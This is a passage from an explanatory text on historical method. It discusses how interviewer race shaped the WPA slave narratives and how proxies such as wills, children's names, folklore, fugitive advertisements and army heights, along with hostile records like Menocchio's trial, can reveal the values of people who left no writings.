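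Both accounts come from the same person, so differences between interviewees cannot explain the contrast. But the interviewer's race was not the only thing that changed. Hamlin thought Butler might restore her welfare payments, and Butler asked leading questions. Hamlin also told Butler that a man from the government, who may have been Ladson, had come about a month earlier, and that she would not let anybody lie about Fuller. She may have been trying to correct the impression left by her first interview.

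Butler still heard some of the harsher testimony. Hamlin told her that owners sometimes sold babies while the mothers were away, although she said that Fuller sold none of his slaves. A reader who counted only Hamlin's opinions of Fuller would miss her account of these sales.

### Escott's comparison

One woman's case cannot show how common this was. For *Slavery Remembered* (1979), the historian Paul Escott classified nearly 2,400 narratives by hand on 81 variables, including attitudes to former masters. He then compared the answers people gave to white and Black interviewers.

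| Answer | Given to white interviewers | Given to Black interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Food was good | 72% | 46% |
| Unfavourable view of former master | 26% | 39% |

The gaps of 26 and 13 points are large, and they go in the direction we would expect if fear and politeness affected the answers. Whether a historian concluded that most enslaved people ate well would depend on which interviews they read, since most did according to the interviews by white staff but not according to the others.

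The interviewer's race may not fully explain either gap. Nobody assigned interviewers at random, and Black staff worked mainly in a few states. Escott also included earlier interviews by researchers from Fisk University, a Black university in Tennessee, so some of the difference could be due to the project or the place. The effect also depends on the subject. Herman Lantz, who studied what the interviewees said about their families, found no sign that the interviewer's race affected the overall picture.

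### A computational test

Nearly forty years later, a Yale undergraduate tested the same idea by computer in *I ain’t tellin’ white folks nuthin* (Kambhampati, 2018). Kambhampati counted words related to violence and contentment in 1,463 interviews for which the interviewer's race was known, 1,177 by white interviewers and 286 by Black ones.

The interviews by Black staff were longer, averaging 1,020 words compared with 741. Kambhampati describes the counts as adjusted for length, but the published figures are averages per interview. The last column of the next table adjusts for length by dividing each ratio by 1.38, the ratio of the average lengths.

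| Words | Uses per interview, white interviewer | Uses per interview, Black interviewer | Ratio | Ratio adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whip, whipped, whipping | 0.41 | 1.15 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| beat, hurt | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| slave patrollers | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Ku Klux Klan | 0.37 | 0.72 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| happy | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Per word spoken, people talked about whipping about twice as much to Black interviewers. The differences in other words for violence are smaller after adjusting for length. The difference for "happy" was not statistically significant in Kambhampati's test.

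To check whether differences between states explained the results, Kambhampati repeated the count for Arkansas alone. The gaps were wider there. For example, words for beating and hurting were 3.3 times as common in interviews by Black staff. But the whipping figures are inconsistent. They imply 396 uses in the 161 Arkansas interviews by Black staff, but only 330 in all 286 interviews by Black staff, including those from Arkansas. Either at least one figure is wrong or the two counts followed different rules.

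Kambhampati also used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates each group's share of each document. One group, which included "whip", "overseer" and "catch", made up 14.2% of the average interview by Black staff and 7.5% of the average interview by white staff. In Arkansas, the corresponding figures for a similar group were 19.3% and 11.9%.

A second program then guessed each interviewer's race from the topics. It was right 92% of the time in Arkansas and about 86% of the time across all the states. Because most interviewers were white, always guessing "white" would have been right 78% of the time in Arkansas and 80% across all the states, so the program improved on that guess by 14 and about 6 percentage points.

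Kambhampati tried to measure attitudes to masters directly, using a general-purpose word list to add up the positive and negative scores of the words in every sentence containing "master". The attempt failed. The list had a strongly positive score for "master" itself, presumably because mastering a skill is good, and a negative score for "free". Removing "master" from the scoring did not produce a significant difference. Researchers who use a ready-made list to score historical texts for values could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

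In Arkansas, the results may also reflect individual interviewers. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *WPA Slave Narratives* reports that four people carried out 85% of the state's interviews. One of them, Samuel Taylor, was Black and completed 130, which could be about four-fifths of the Arkansas interviews by Black staff in the test. He also had a reputation as the best interviewer in the whole project. A program that seems to detect the race of Arkansas interviewers may therefore be mostly detecting features of Taylor's interviews.

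### Public and hidden transcripts

The political scientist James Scott offered an influential explanation for such gaps in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He distinguished the public transcript, which is how subordinate people speak and act in front of those with power over them, from the hidden transcript, which is what they say when the powerful are not there. A tenant who praises the landlord to his face and curses him at home is using both.

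Martin Jackson, a former slave in Texas, said that many people closed the door before they told the truth about slavery, and that with the door open they talked about how kind their masters had been. The novelist and anthropologist Zora Neale Hurston, who worked for the Florida project, described a related tactic she called "feather-bed resistance", in which people smothered an unwelcome question in laughter and pleasantries.

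The two transcripts can appear in the same answer. Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?* (2016) discusses an interview that the historian Catherine Stewart analysed. James Bolton told a white interviewer that his owner never let an overseer whip anyone, drew no blood and left no big bruises. He added that the owner did all the whipping himself and could burn people up with the lash. A sympathetic white listener could take this as praise for a considerate master, while a different listener would hear cruelty. A program that scored the passage for approval could rate it as approving or disapproving, depending on which phrases it weighted.

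Scott's distinction explains the direction of Escott's gaps, but it does not show that the hidden transcript is what people really think. His critics argue that people also perform for their friends. Someone who admires a landlord may keep quiet about it among neighbours who hate him, or may exaggerate an act of defiance to impress them. Scott himself described the hidden transcript as speech for a different audience under different constraints.

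Portelli's experience also suggests that the best interviewer is not always someone similar to the interviewee. When he and his students studied a student protest movement, some interviewees stalled because they thought a fellow student should already know the answers. They explained more to Portelli, a professor who did not know. A Black working-class American woman once told him she did not trust him, then talked for two hours about experiences that explained why. White interviewers in the 1930s sometimes heard frank answers too. John Faulk, who recorded former slaves, recalled that when he told an old man he believed in giving Black people rights, the man replied that nobody could give him a right he was born with.

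### Can the effect be subtracted?

It is tempting to correct the record by subtracting the interviewer effect. For views of former masters, Escott's figures give two equations:

26 = true share + effect of white interviewers

39 = true share + effect of Black interviewers

The two equations have three unknowns, so they can't be solved. Subtracting one from the other shows only that the two effects differ by 13 points. If Black interviewers had no effect, the true share was 39%. If their presence or questions added 5 points by leading people to sound more critical than they were, it was 34%. If people were still cautious with them and this removed 15 points, it was 54%.

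Interviewees had reason to be cautious with any interviewer. Some elderly people hoped that the government would help them, and anyone might have worried about who would read the transcript. If a researcher assumes that Black interviewers never made people sound more critical than they were, 39% is a lower bound. This is weaker and easier to defend than assuming that 39% is the true figure, but it still requires that the people Black interviewers spoke to were comparable with the rest.

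Reweighting the interviews by the interviewer's race doesn't solve the problem either. Escott's two figures average 28.5% with the mix of interviewers in Kambhampati's sample, and would average 32.5% with equal numbers of Black and white interviewers. There is no correct mix to weight towards, as there is for the proportion of labourers in a district, which a census can supply. It is clearer to report the two figures separately and give the interviewers' race for each.

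A better design would assign interviewers at random, which would show how much the interviewer's race changed the answers but not which answers were sincere. To judge sincerity, a researcher needs outside evidence, which is sometimes available for factual claims. Henrietta King said that her owner had crushed her jaw as a punishment when she was a child. A white official who doubted the story visited her and found the injury exactly as her Black interviewer had described it. According to NCpedia, Cornelia Andrews denied ever having been beaten until her daughter told her to show the interviewer her scars.

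Attitudes leave no physical evidence, such as a scar, that a researcher could check. A researcher can compare what people said with what they did, such as whether they stayed with a former owner after emancipation, but people also stayed out of fear. Even a candid answer may reflect adaptive preferences, meaning hopes that people have lowered to fit what they could get.

### Using spoken testimony with language models

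Language models now make it practical to study the values expressed in large collections of interviews. In *American Life Histories*, Lagakos, Michalopoulos and Voth (2025) studied more than 1,400 life stories that government-employed writers collected from older Americans in the 1930s. They combined human readings with language models to identify turning points, sources of meaning and satisfaction with life. Family and close relationships mattered, but work and contributions to the community also mattered, more than earlier research had suggested. Women were more likely than men to mention painful family events, such as losing a parent.

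Under some conditions, the models' answers were indistinguishable from those of human readers. This is good evidence that a model can extract what a transcript contains. It doesn't show whether the person spoke freely or the writer recorded the story fairly, because human readers would also have difficulty judging that from the same page.

Information about the interview therefore has to stay attached to the text. If the training text contains only the story, the model has no direct way to tell an answer given to Butler from one given to Ladson. *How Did Authors' Race and Written Dialect Usage* (2026) coded 132 life histories from North Carolina for features including the race of the writer and the interviewee and any use of written dialect. Anyone training a model on such material could use these labels to compare answers by interviewer, as Escott did.

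Old collections also raise problems of consent. Hamlin did not know that Butler was recording her memories of slavery, or that strangers would read them on a computer. Other people withheld their memories, and Whitwell argues that their silence could be deliberate.

Projects that record speech today can set terms of use beforehand, and they have chosen quite different ones. Mozilla's Common Voice asked volunteers to donate recordings for anyone to use. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered recordings for speech technology under a licence meant to keep control with Māori and ensure they benefit. Open terms make it easier for developers to include a language, while restrictive terms may persuade people who would otherwise refuse to take part. Portelli asks oral historians to do more than get permission, by giving interviewees a copy of the tape and finding ways to make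 the work useful to their communities.

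## Proxy sources: wills, names, folklore and conduct

Many people who never wrote anything or gave an interview still did things that others recorded. They named their children, left money to the Church, joined armies and ran away from their owners. A proxy source is evidence made for another purpose, such as a will or a trial record, from which researchers infer values. Proxy sources often include people who are missing from letters and books. A baptism register, for example, lists the labourer's children alongside the landowner's, though it doesn't explain why the parents chose each name.

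### From a trace to a value

Suppose the landlord's steward wrote in his estate book that a labourer took off his hat as the landlord rode past. To get from this trace to what the labourer valued, a historian has to work through three steps:

1. Establish the behaviour. The labourer may really have taken off his hat, or the steward may have written the same thing about everyone.
2. Establish the options. The historian needs to know what else the labourer could have done and what it would have cost him.
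3. Infer the value. Only then can the historian ask what someone must have cared about to choose as he did.

A historian who skips the middle step treats every act as a free choice. If the landlord evicted people who kept their hats on, nearly everyone would have taken theirs off, whatever they thought of him.

A simple choice model makes this more exact. Let v be how much a person favours deferring for its own sake, with a negative number for someone who objects to it. Let k be the outside pressure to defer, such as the threat of eviction. Then

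chance of deferring = 1 / (1 + e^−(v + k))

Suppose v is 1 for people who approve of the norm and −1 for people who disapprove. The pressure k is 0 if refusing carries no penalty and 4 if a family could lose its home for refusing. The last column of the table assumes the historian initially thought the labourer was equally likely to approve or disapprove.

| Recorded act | Chance if he approves | Chance if he disapproves | Chance that he approves, given the act |
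|---|---|---|---|
| Defers, no penalty for refusing | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Defers under threat of eviction | 99.3% | 95.3% | 51% |
| Refuses, no penalty | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| Refuses under threat of eviction | 0.7% | 4.7% | 12% |

Refusing to follow a norm under threat is strong evidence that people disagree with it, because few would risk losing their home to defy a norm they approve of. Their obedience under the same threat is almost no evidence that they approve.

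Observing more people is of limited help. Under the threat, raising the share of labourers who approved of the norm from 18% to 67% would raise the share who defer only from 96% to 98%. Few estate books are accurate enough to show that difference, and the historian would also need to know the exact strength of the threat.

A more basic problem with the model is that v and k affect behaviour only through their sum. Someone with v = 1 under no pressure defers 73% of the time, and so does someone with v = −3 under a pressure of 4. A historian can't tell the willing person from the resentful one using records of their behaviour unless another source shows how much pressure each was under.

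Inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning technique for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, has the same ambiguity. Any behaviour is consistent with an agent that cares about nothing, since every action is then as good as every other. The technique therefore needs assumptions about the agent's options and how well it chooses among them. A program that learned from the estate book, with no information about evictions, would probably infer that the labourers liked taking off their hats.

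Historians can partly separate fear from sincere deference when the pressure on people changes but their values stay much the same. Suppose tenants took off their hats to a landlord who evicted people. If his heir stopped the evictions and half the tenants kept their hats on the following year, the earlier deference was probably mostly fear.

### Religious clauses in Provençal wills

In 1973 the historian Michel Vovelle published a study of religious feeling in Provence, in southern France, based on wills. Catholics could use a will to provide for their souls as well as pass on their property. The opening lines might call on God, the Virgin Mary and the saints. Testators could also ask for burial in a holy place, leave offerings to the Church, and pay priests to say masses for their souls in perpetuity.

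*The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (Blanc, 2023) describes how Vovelle studied eighteenth-century wills from a wide range of Provençal towns and villages. He counted how many testators used secular language in the opening clause, which rose over the century, and how many asked for perpetual masses, which fell. Vovelle interpreted this as a change in collective feeling. Other historians found similar changes in parts of Paris, in Burgundy and around Lyon and Grenoble, but there is much less evidence of one in Brittany, which remained strongly Catholic.

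Wills covered the population of Provence unusually well. People of every social class left them, though wealthier people were slightly more likely to. In some places more than 80% of people left a will, so the bounds there would be less than 20 points wide. Blanc adds that the upper classes remained more devout, so their extra wills would make Provence look more religious than it was.

It is harder to reconstruct the options a testator had. He may have accepted the notary's usual opening, in which case a new formula could spread without any change in belief. Perpetual masses are better evidence because they took money from the heirs. As in the choice model, paying for them is a fairly strong sign of belief, but not paying is only a weak sign of unbelief, since the testator may have been short of money or may have trusted his widow to arrange the prayers.

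A quarrel with the clergy could also have reduced gifts to the Church. Blanc describes the bitter conflict over Jansenism, a strict Catholic movement that the pope condemned in 1713. Bishops and senior clergy often denied the sacraments and burial in consecrated ground to people who could not prove that they accepted the condemnation. A devout Jansenist might well have responded by leaving the Church less money, even though their faith in God was as strong as before.

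Wills can also make a change look more recent than it was. Pammer (1994), in *Modeling Religion*, found that Austrian testators began hesitantly to abandon the elaborate piety of the Counter-Reformation in the 1770s. The change was fastest in the 1780s and ended in the 1790s. Pammer dates the underlying change in outlook to 30 or 40 years earlier and finds it across the whole population. If this is right, a historian who relied on the wills would date the change a generation too late and give too much credit to government officials, who were promoting a reformed Catholicism when the wills changed.

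### Children's names

Almost all parents name their children, and a labourer can choose an unusual name as easily as a landowner can. Names are therefore one of the few proxies that cover rich and poor on similar terms. Researchers generally treat common names as a sign that parents wanted a child to fit in, and rare names as a sign of individualism.

Beck Knudsen, in *Those Who Stayed*, tested this idea on the mass emigration from Scandinavia in the nineteenth century. She reasoned that individualistic people would find it easier to leave their relatives and neighbours, and used censuses and passenger lists to compare people who left with people who stayed. Children were more likely to emigrate later in life if they came from nuclear families, if their parents had used unconventional names, or if their parents had weak ties to their own birthplaces.

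This is a useful check because the parents chose the name long before the child decided whether to leave. Beck Knudsen also found that the link was weaker where emigrating was socially easier. The choice model predicts this too, because many ordinary people will go when leaving is easy, so emigrating reveals less about them than when only people with a strong inclination to go will do it.

Her results also imply a survivorship problem for later historians. If the more individualistic families left, Scandinavian records from the following decades describe a population that had become more conformist partly because those families were gone.

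Custom limits what a name can reveal. According to *All the Names*, a research project on naming practices, tradition once led many people to share the same few names across generations. Variety grew slowly and unevenly from the eighteenth century as parents felt less need to choose religious names or pass names down within the family. A rare name is therefore stronger evidence of individualism in a village where first sons customarily took their grandfather's name than in one where parents chose freely. A researcher who compares the number of rare names in the two villages without allowing for custom will confuse a difference in rules with a difference in values.

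Names are less useful for measuring piety. Blanc compares Basses-Alpes, a secular area of Provence, with Bas-Rhin, a religious area of Alsace. In 1791 the revolutionary government required priests to swear loyalty to it. About 20% of priests in Basses-Alpes refused, compared with about 90% in Bas-Rhin, and Easter attendance in the 1960s shows a similar gap. But the probability of having a religious name was 64% in one area and 68% in the other, a gap that a small shift in fashion could easily hide. One likely reason for the small gap is that an unbeliever could name a son Jean after the boy's grandfather without thinking about the saint.

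Names are good for tracking sudden changes because parents choose them every day. *The Effect of World War I on Naming Patterns* uses the names of about 9.5 million people to follow morale month by month, when there were no opinion polls and censors controlled what people could print. The war's effect on names was largest early on and gradually faded, which the paper interprets as people becoming used to the war. That may be right, but parents also tire of a fashionable name once the neighbours have used it, which would produce a similar curve even if morale had stayed the same.

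### Folklore

Some societies left no wills or baptism registers, but collectors wrote down their stories. *Folklore* (2021), by the economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue, uses Yuri Berezkin's catalogue of motifs in the oral traditions of about 1,000 societies. A motif is an episode or image that storytellers reuse, such as a trickster who cheats his neighbours.

Michalopoulos and Xue first checked that the catalogue reflected how people had lived, by comparing each group's motifs with its environment and social organisation. They then used software and human readers to classify motifs about gender roles, risk and antisocial behaviour. Finally, they compared the stories with anthropologists' records of each group's customs and with surveys of people today.

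Societies whose tales showed men as dominant and women as submissive tended to subordinate women, both in the past and now. People from groups whose tales portrayed challenges and competitions as more harmful than beneficial were more averse to risk. Those from groups whose tales more often showed the trickster being punished were more trusting. The patterns also appeared among the children of immigrants, who had grown up outside the country the stories came from, so the results are less likely to merely reflect conditions in that country.

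The comparison with surveys is a stronger test than most proxies get. But the surveys describe living people, so the match does not show that people held these values in any earlier period. As with the oral traditions in the previous section, each teller could adapt a story for the audience, which here included the collector. A storyteller might have left out rude or rebellious tales if the collector was a missionary.

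Neighbouring societies also borrow each other's stories, so 1,000 societies provide fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. A more serious limit for the district is that each score describes a whole society. Landowners and labourers may have grown up with the same tale about a clever servant who outwits his master, but sided with different characters.

### Advertisements for people who escaped slavery

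Enslavers in North America placed newspaper advertisements to recover people who had escaped. The advertisements often described a person's height, complexion, scars, clothing, skills, family connections and likely destination, according to Freedom on the Move, a database of these notices. An advertisement is often the only surviving record of the person's life.

YES! Magazine's *What Fugitive Slave Ads Reveal About the Roots of Black Resistance* (2020) quotes an advertisement in which Thomas Jefferson, the future US president, offered 40 shillings for the return of a man named Sandy. By then, the database of these advertisements held more than 27,000. An article republished by FEE, an American foundation, estimates that southern newspapers printed perhaps 200,000, so researchers had collected roughly one in seven.

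Unlike someone who takes off a hat under threat, a fugitive acted despite the risk of capture, violent punishment and permanent separation from family, so the decision to run away is strong evidence that the person rejected the life they were escaping. Jefferson's notice is better evidence of what Sandy wanted than any number of enslavers' reports that their workers were content.

The advertisement does not show exactly what the person was rejecting. The historian Joshua Rothman writes that some people left temporarily to protest mistreatment, others went to find relatives, and many simply wanted freedom. A likely destination can help distinguish these motives. If an enslaver wrote that a woman had probably gone to the plantation where her husband lived, family may have been her main reason. But the destination was the enslaver's guess, and 64 Parishes points out that these details come to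 us through enslavers' perceptions.

The writer's purpose makes some details more reliable than others. Someone who wanted a fugitive back had good reason to describe scars and clothing accurately, but no need to be fair about motives or character.

The collection also has a selection problem. Advertising cost money, so enslavers probably advertised less often for people they expected to return within days or thought not worth a reward. Rothman says that hundreds of thousands of people tried to escape and that many left no trace. Staying is not good evidence of consent either. Most of the millions of people who lived in slavery never appeared in an advertisement, but a mother who stayed with three small children may have wanted freedom as much as Sandy did.

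### The dispute over historical heights

Economic historians have argued for years about adult height, a proxy that seems much simpler than a will or an escape. Height depends partly on childhood food and health, so historians use a generation's average height to judge its living conditions. Army records suggest that average height fell for several decades among American men born after about 1830, although the economy was growing quickly. Height isn't a value, but the dispute is the clearest case of selection changing what a proxy appears to show.

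In *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017) argue that the change may have been in who enlisted. The American army relied mainly on volunteers. Taller men tended to be healthier and more productive, so as the economy grew, they had better alternatives to the army.

Suppose that half of 1,000 young men are 175 cm tall and half are 169 cm, for an average of 172 cm. If 20% of each group enlist, the average recruit is also 172 cm tall. A generation later, the population's heights are the same, but better jobs have reduced enlistment among the taller men to 10%. The army now gets 50 tall recruits and 100 short ones, whose average height is 171 cm. Army records would therefore show a 1 cm fall in average height that did not occur in the population. Reweighting by occupation would not remove this error, because the selection happens within groups.

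To test the idea, Bodenhorn and colleagues collected 169 height samples from 101 studies and looked for falls in height of at least 1 cm in a decade. Armies that conscripted men usually measured nearly all of them, so who chose to enlist mattered much less. Such a fall appeared in 20% of the conscript samples, more than half of the volunteer samples and 70% of the prisoner samples. After adjusting for factors such as the size and length of each sample, they found that a fall was 37 percentage points more likely among volunteers than conscripts.

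They also compared men within the Union Army, the northern side in the American Civil War. Among men born in the same year who had finished growing, those who enlisted in 1864 were shorter on average than those who enlisted in 1862, by between half an inch and nearly an inch in the birth years shown. The two groups should have had the same average height, so something related to height was affecting when men enlisted.

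Komlos and A'Hearn (2019), in *Clarifications of a Puzzle*, accept that later recruits were shorter, and note that an observer said so in 1869. But they argue that historians could allow for this by comparing men who enlisted in the same year. Selection would distort the trend only if it affected men from different birth years differently, and Komlos and A'Hearn found no significant sign of this in the data with the most accurate ages. Among men who enlisted in the same year, those born later were generally shorter.

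The last comparison is not decisive, because within one enlistment year, men born later are also younger. The difference could therefore partly reflect who enlists at 23 and who enlists at 30. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2019) also reply in *Diagnosing Sample-Selection Bias in Historical Heights* that their test can detect selection but cannot correct for it. A sample that passes the test may still give the wrong trend.

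Zimran (2018), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, tried to measure the bias directly. He linked recruits to their census records from adolescence and modelled who enlisted. The model needed a variable that affected enlistment but not height. He chose each county's vote for Abraham Lincoln in 1860, because support for Lincoln could plausibly make a man more willing to join the Union Army.

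The correction reduced the estimated fall in average height between the birth years 1832 and 1860 from 1.29 inches to 0.64 inches, which was still too large for Zimran to attribute to chance. The bias arose mainly because the later-born men had joined the peacetime army, whose recruits were shorter relative to the population than the Union Army's. The correction works only if the vote had no separate connection with height, and Bodenhorn and colleagues warn that it may fail if several unmeasured traits influenced enlistment.

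By Zimran's estimate, which seems the best available, about half of the apparent decline in height came from who enlisted, and the rest was probably real. Komlos and A'Hearn also cite estimates that Americans' food intake fell by 9% to 14% before the Civil War, and those estimates don't rely on recruits' measurements. But *A Post Bellum Paradox* (2024) suggests that women and non-white men may not have experienced the decline equally.

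### When agreement between proxies counts

Triangulation means comparing estimates from different kinds of evidence to see whether they agree. *Shrinking in a growing economy is not so puzzling after all* (2018), another reply to Bodenhorn and colleagues, also relies on it. The paper argues that men and women could hardly have selected themselves into scores of independent samples in ways that biased them all in the same direction.

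The argument works only if the errors are independent, and separate samples don't guarantee that. Better jobs could keep tall men out of both the army and prison. Soldiers in one archive and prisoners in another would then show the same false decline in height because of the same selection bias.

Suppose each proxy has a typical error of s, and the errors of any two proxies have a correlation of r. If a researcher averages n proxies, the typical error of the average is

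s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

If each proxy has a typical error of s = 10 points and the errors are independent, four proxies reduce the typical error to 5 points and a hundred reduce it to 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, four proxies reduce it only to 7.9 points and a hundred to 7.1, so adding more sources soon stops helping when they are wrong for the same reason.

The decline of religion in France is a better case for triangulation. Besides the wills and the priests who refused the oath, Blanc studied family size, using online family trees for 31,553 people. Catholic teaching condemned contraception, so we might expect couples who cared less about the Church's rules to have fewer children. Family size began to fall around 1760, and it fell earlier in regions where fewer priests refused the oath. Before 1760, there was no link between oath refusal and family size.

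Notaries wrote the wills, parish clergy recorded the births, and priests took the oath in public under a new government. A change in notaries' habits could not have made families smaller. But the errors could still have a common cause. If people had become poorer, they might have paid for fewer masses and had fewer children without losing any faith.

Blanc compared people born in the same district whose parents had come from different districts. These people would have faced much the same prices and local rules, but those whose parents came from places where more priests refused the oath had more children. This suggests that families brought different values with them.

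Agreement is also more convincing when the sources had opposite reasons to mislead. Enslavers listed whip scars in advertisements to recover fugitives, not to expose cruelty. Formerly enslaved people who described whippings to interviewers decades later were not relying on those advertisements, so it is hard to think of an error that would affect both.

### Narrowing the range for the district

Suppose two lists survive from the district of 1,000 adults. One names 70 labourers who gave a day's wages towards a memorial to the landlord's father. Their chapel organised the collection, and the estate never learned who had given. The other names 420 labourers who joined a league that opposed deference to landlords, although the landlord evicted any members he discovered. Nobody is on both lists.

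Both acts required sacrifice, and nobody with power over the labourers was pushing them to do either. If the donors approved of deference and the league's members did not, between 70 and 280 of the 700 labourers approved (10% to 40%). The researcher can add these numbers to the 165 landowners and tradespeople who approved, assuming as before that the surviving authors were typical of their groups.

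| Evidence about labourers | Labourers who approve | Approval in the district |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 700 | 16.5% to 86.5% |
| The two lists | 70 to 280 | 23.5% to 44.5% |

The range shrinks from 70 points to 21 and still includes the true figure of 30.5%. Every figure in the new range is below 50%, so we can conclude that most people in the district did not approve of the norm, although 74% of the surviving authors did. We could not have concluded this from the surviving texts alone.

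The result depends on what the two acts meant to the people who performed them. For example, the league might also have paid for members' funerals. If 140 of its members joined only for that and had no objection to deference, as many as 420 labourers could have approved. The upper limit would rise to 58.5%, and the researcher could no longer rule out a majority.

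## Reading hostile records and silences

Suppose the landlord who evicted members of the league had a steward who wrote in the estate book that idle and seditious men had been meeting at the chapel to plot against the family. The steward wanted to justify the evictions, but a historian can also learn from his entry that labourers met at the chapel and that he was worried about them. Historians call this reading against the grain, which means using a document to learn about people whose views its author did not mean to record. Those who study heresy, slavery and revolt often have little except hostile records to work with.

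A historian who distrusts the steward still has to decide which parts of the entry to believe, and it is tempting to believe whatever makes the labourers look best.

### A miller and his inquisitors

The best-known example is the trial of an Italian miller, which Ginzburg (1976) studied in *El queso y los gusanos* (*The Cheese and the Worms* in English). Domenico Scandella, whom everyone called Menocchio, was born in 1532 and lived in Montereale, a village in north-eastern Italy. He rented two mills, could read and write, and had served as mayor. In 1583 the parish priest denounced him to the Inquisition, the Church's court for heresy. Ginzburg's reading of the trial has four main steps:

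1. Work out what the questioner expected. The inquisitors wanted to know which errors Menocchio held, and one villager had already told them that his opinions were of Luther's kind.
2. Find the answers that the questions cannot explain. Menocchio said that earth, air, water and fire were once mixed together in a chaos, which set into a mass as milk sets into cheese. Worms appeared in it. These were the angels, and God was among them.
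3. Look for the source of those answers. Ginzburg traced the word "chaos" to a popular chronicle and other learned terms to a cheap religious anthology that Menocchio had bought in Venice. He concluded that the cheese did not come from the books.
4. Explain what is left over. The image resembles Asian myths in which the world thickens out of a primordial sea, like milk. Ginzburg infers that Menocchio drew on an old oral culture of the countryside, which also shaped how he understood his books.

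On 12 May 1584, the inquisitor pointed out that Menocchio had described God both as eternal with the chaos and as made from it. Menocchio replied that God had always been there but at first was not alive and did not know himself, like a child in the womb. When the inquisitor asked whether God could have made the world without the chaos, Menocchio said that nobody, including God, could make anything without matter. The inquisitor also asked who moved the chaos, and Menocchio said that it moved itself.

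Menocchio could easily have returned to orthodoxy when answering several of these questions, but he did not. A childhood friend had also advised him to answer only what the court asked. His answers are therefore good evidence of what he thought, like a labourer's refusal to defer under threat of eviction.

Menocchio's plainer statements are more useful for inferring values than his comparison of the world's creation to the making of cheese. He told the court that using Latin in lawsuits betrayed the poor, who could not follow what people were saying about them. He complained that the Church owned too much land and oppressed its tenants. He thought that God loved Christians, Turks and Jews equally, and that the essence of religion was loving God and one's neighbour. A historian does not need a theory of ancient oral culture to accept that he held these views, because he expressed them to people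 who had the power to have him killed. After a second trial, the Venetian authorities probably burned him in 1599.

Ginzburg had already used the gap between questions and answers to study the *benandanti*, people from the same region who said they fought battles in spirit, armed with fennel branches, to protect the harvest. The inquisitors took them for witches. According to the Balzan Foundation (2022), the *benandanti* gave more or less the standard description of a witches' sabbath only after fifty years of questions and threats. A historian who had only the later trials would see suspects agreeing with their judges and might conclude that the judges had been right. The early trials are much better evidence because the suspects had not yet learned what the inquisitors wanted to hear.

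### Where the miller got his ideas

A mismatch between question and answer shows that the answer did not come from the questioner, but not where it did come from. Levine and Vahed, in *Ginzburg's Menocchio*, object that Ginzburg never specifies the oral culture he credits, and they quote his admission that the hypothesis is unproven.

Levine and Vahed suggest that Menocchio had read the Koran, which had appeared in Italian in Venice in 1547. A man named Simon, a convert from Judaism, once spent a night talking with him and thought that the "most beautiful book" Menocchio mentioned must be the Koran. This is hearsay, because the court heard it from a priest and did not question Simon. They also pair many of Menocchio's statements with verses from the Koran.

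The idea deserves more attention than Ginzburg gave it, but pairing heresies with verses is weak evidence for it. Levine and Vahed chose the heresies first and then looked for matching verses, and a long religious book will contain parallels to many opinions. Some of the matches also fail. Menocchio told the court that the crucified man was one of God's sons, as all people are, but one of the verses Levine and Vahed quote denies that God has a son.

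Menocchio himself gave another explanation, that he had read about the chaos and formed the rest in his own brain. Neither side can rule this out. If he was right, the cheese is evidence about one inventive man and only weak evidence about the countryside.

Levine and Vahed also warn against reading too much into Menocchio's exact words. He was frightened, he probably spoke the local dialect, and a court scribe wrote down what he said. Such a record can preserve his repeated complaints about the clergy better than the fine details of his theology.

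### Can one miller stand for a class?

The French historian François Furet argued that the lower classes could enter history only through numbers, in the study of populations. Ginzburg replied that this would condemn them to silence, and that it would be absurd to ignore an individual when the documents allow us to know one.

Ginzburg accepts that Menocchio was not typical, but argues that an extreme case can still show historians by contrast what was usual, and can show what ideas the culture made possible. Menocchio had to build his view of the universe from the words and images available to him.

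This defence is reasonable, but it supports a claim about what people could think, not how many thought it. One labourer on trial for refusing to defer would lower the upper bound for approval in the district from 86.5% to 86.4%.

The neighbours' testimony suggests that most villagers tolerated Menocchio. Some had known him for thirty or forty years, and he had apparently held some of his opinions for almost as long. Levine and Vahed mention one earlier anonymous complaint, which came to nothing. One man who said he would die for the faith also said he was fond of Menocchio. We can't tell how many villagers agreed with him, because anyone who did had good reason to hide it from the court.

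The Inquisition tried people whose opinions had upset someone, so the millers in its records are not a random sample either. Menocchio was unusually talkative as well as literate. Fletcher (1999) quotes a reviewer, Michael Hunter, who expected few readers to accept that the miller expressed "a lively and homogeneous peasant culture". The criticism is slightly unfair to Ginzburg, who says in his preface that he does not assume a single culture shared by peasants and artisans, though many readers have taken the book to describe one.

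Historians depend less on any one person when more testimony survives. Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022), in *Unsilencing Colonial Archives via Automated Entity Recognition*, describe how the historian Marjoleine Kars used 900 testimonies by enslaved people from the Dutch colony of Berbice, in what is now Guyana. Officials recorded the testimonies after a revolt that began in 1763. One eccentric matters far less among 900 people, but they all faced interrogators who wanted to know who was guilty, so their answers may share an error that averaging cannot remove.

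### Turning official accounts of revolt upside down

Officials who put down revolts wrote a great deal about the people they were fighting. In *The Prose of Counter-Insurgency*, the Indian historian Ranajit Guha studies how this writing affected histories of peasant uprisings in British India. He divides the literature into primary discourse (officials' reports from the time), secondary discourse (memoirs and histories, often by former officials) and tertiary discourse (the work of later historians). He finds that writers in all three treated uprisings as spontaneous outbursts, or explained them by economic conditions, and left out what the peasants thought they were doing.

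Guha's remedy is to use the officials' hostility as evidence. Suppose a magistrate reported that a fanatical mob had defied the authority of the state and burned a moneylender's account books. A historian using Guha's approach would accept the magistrate's account of what the rebels did but reverse his judgements of them. "Defied" suggests that the rebels no longer accepted the magistrate's authority. They burned the moneylender's account books when they could have stolen his grain, so debt was probably one of their grievances. The magistrate disliked the rebels, but he had little reason to invent a detail that gave them an understandable motive.

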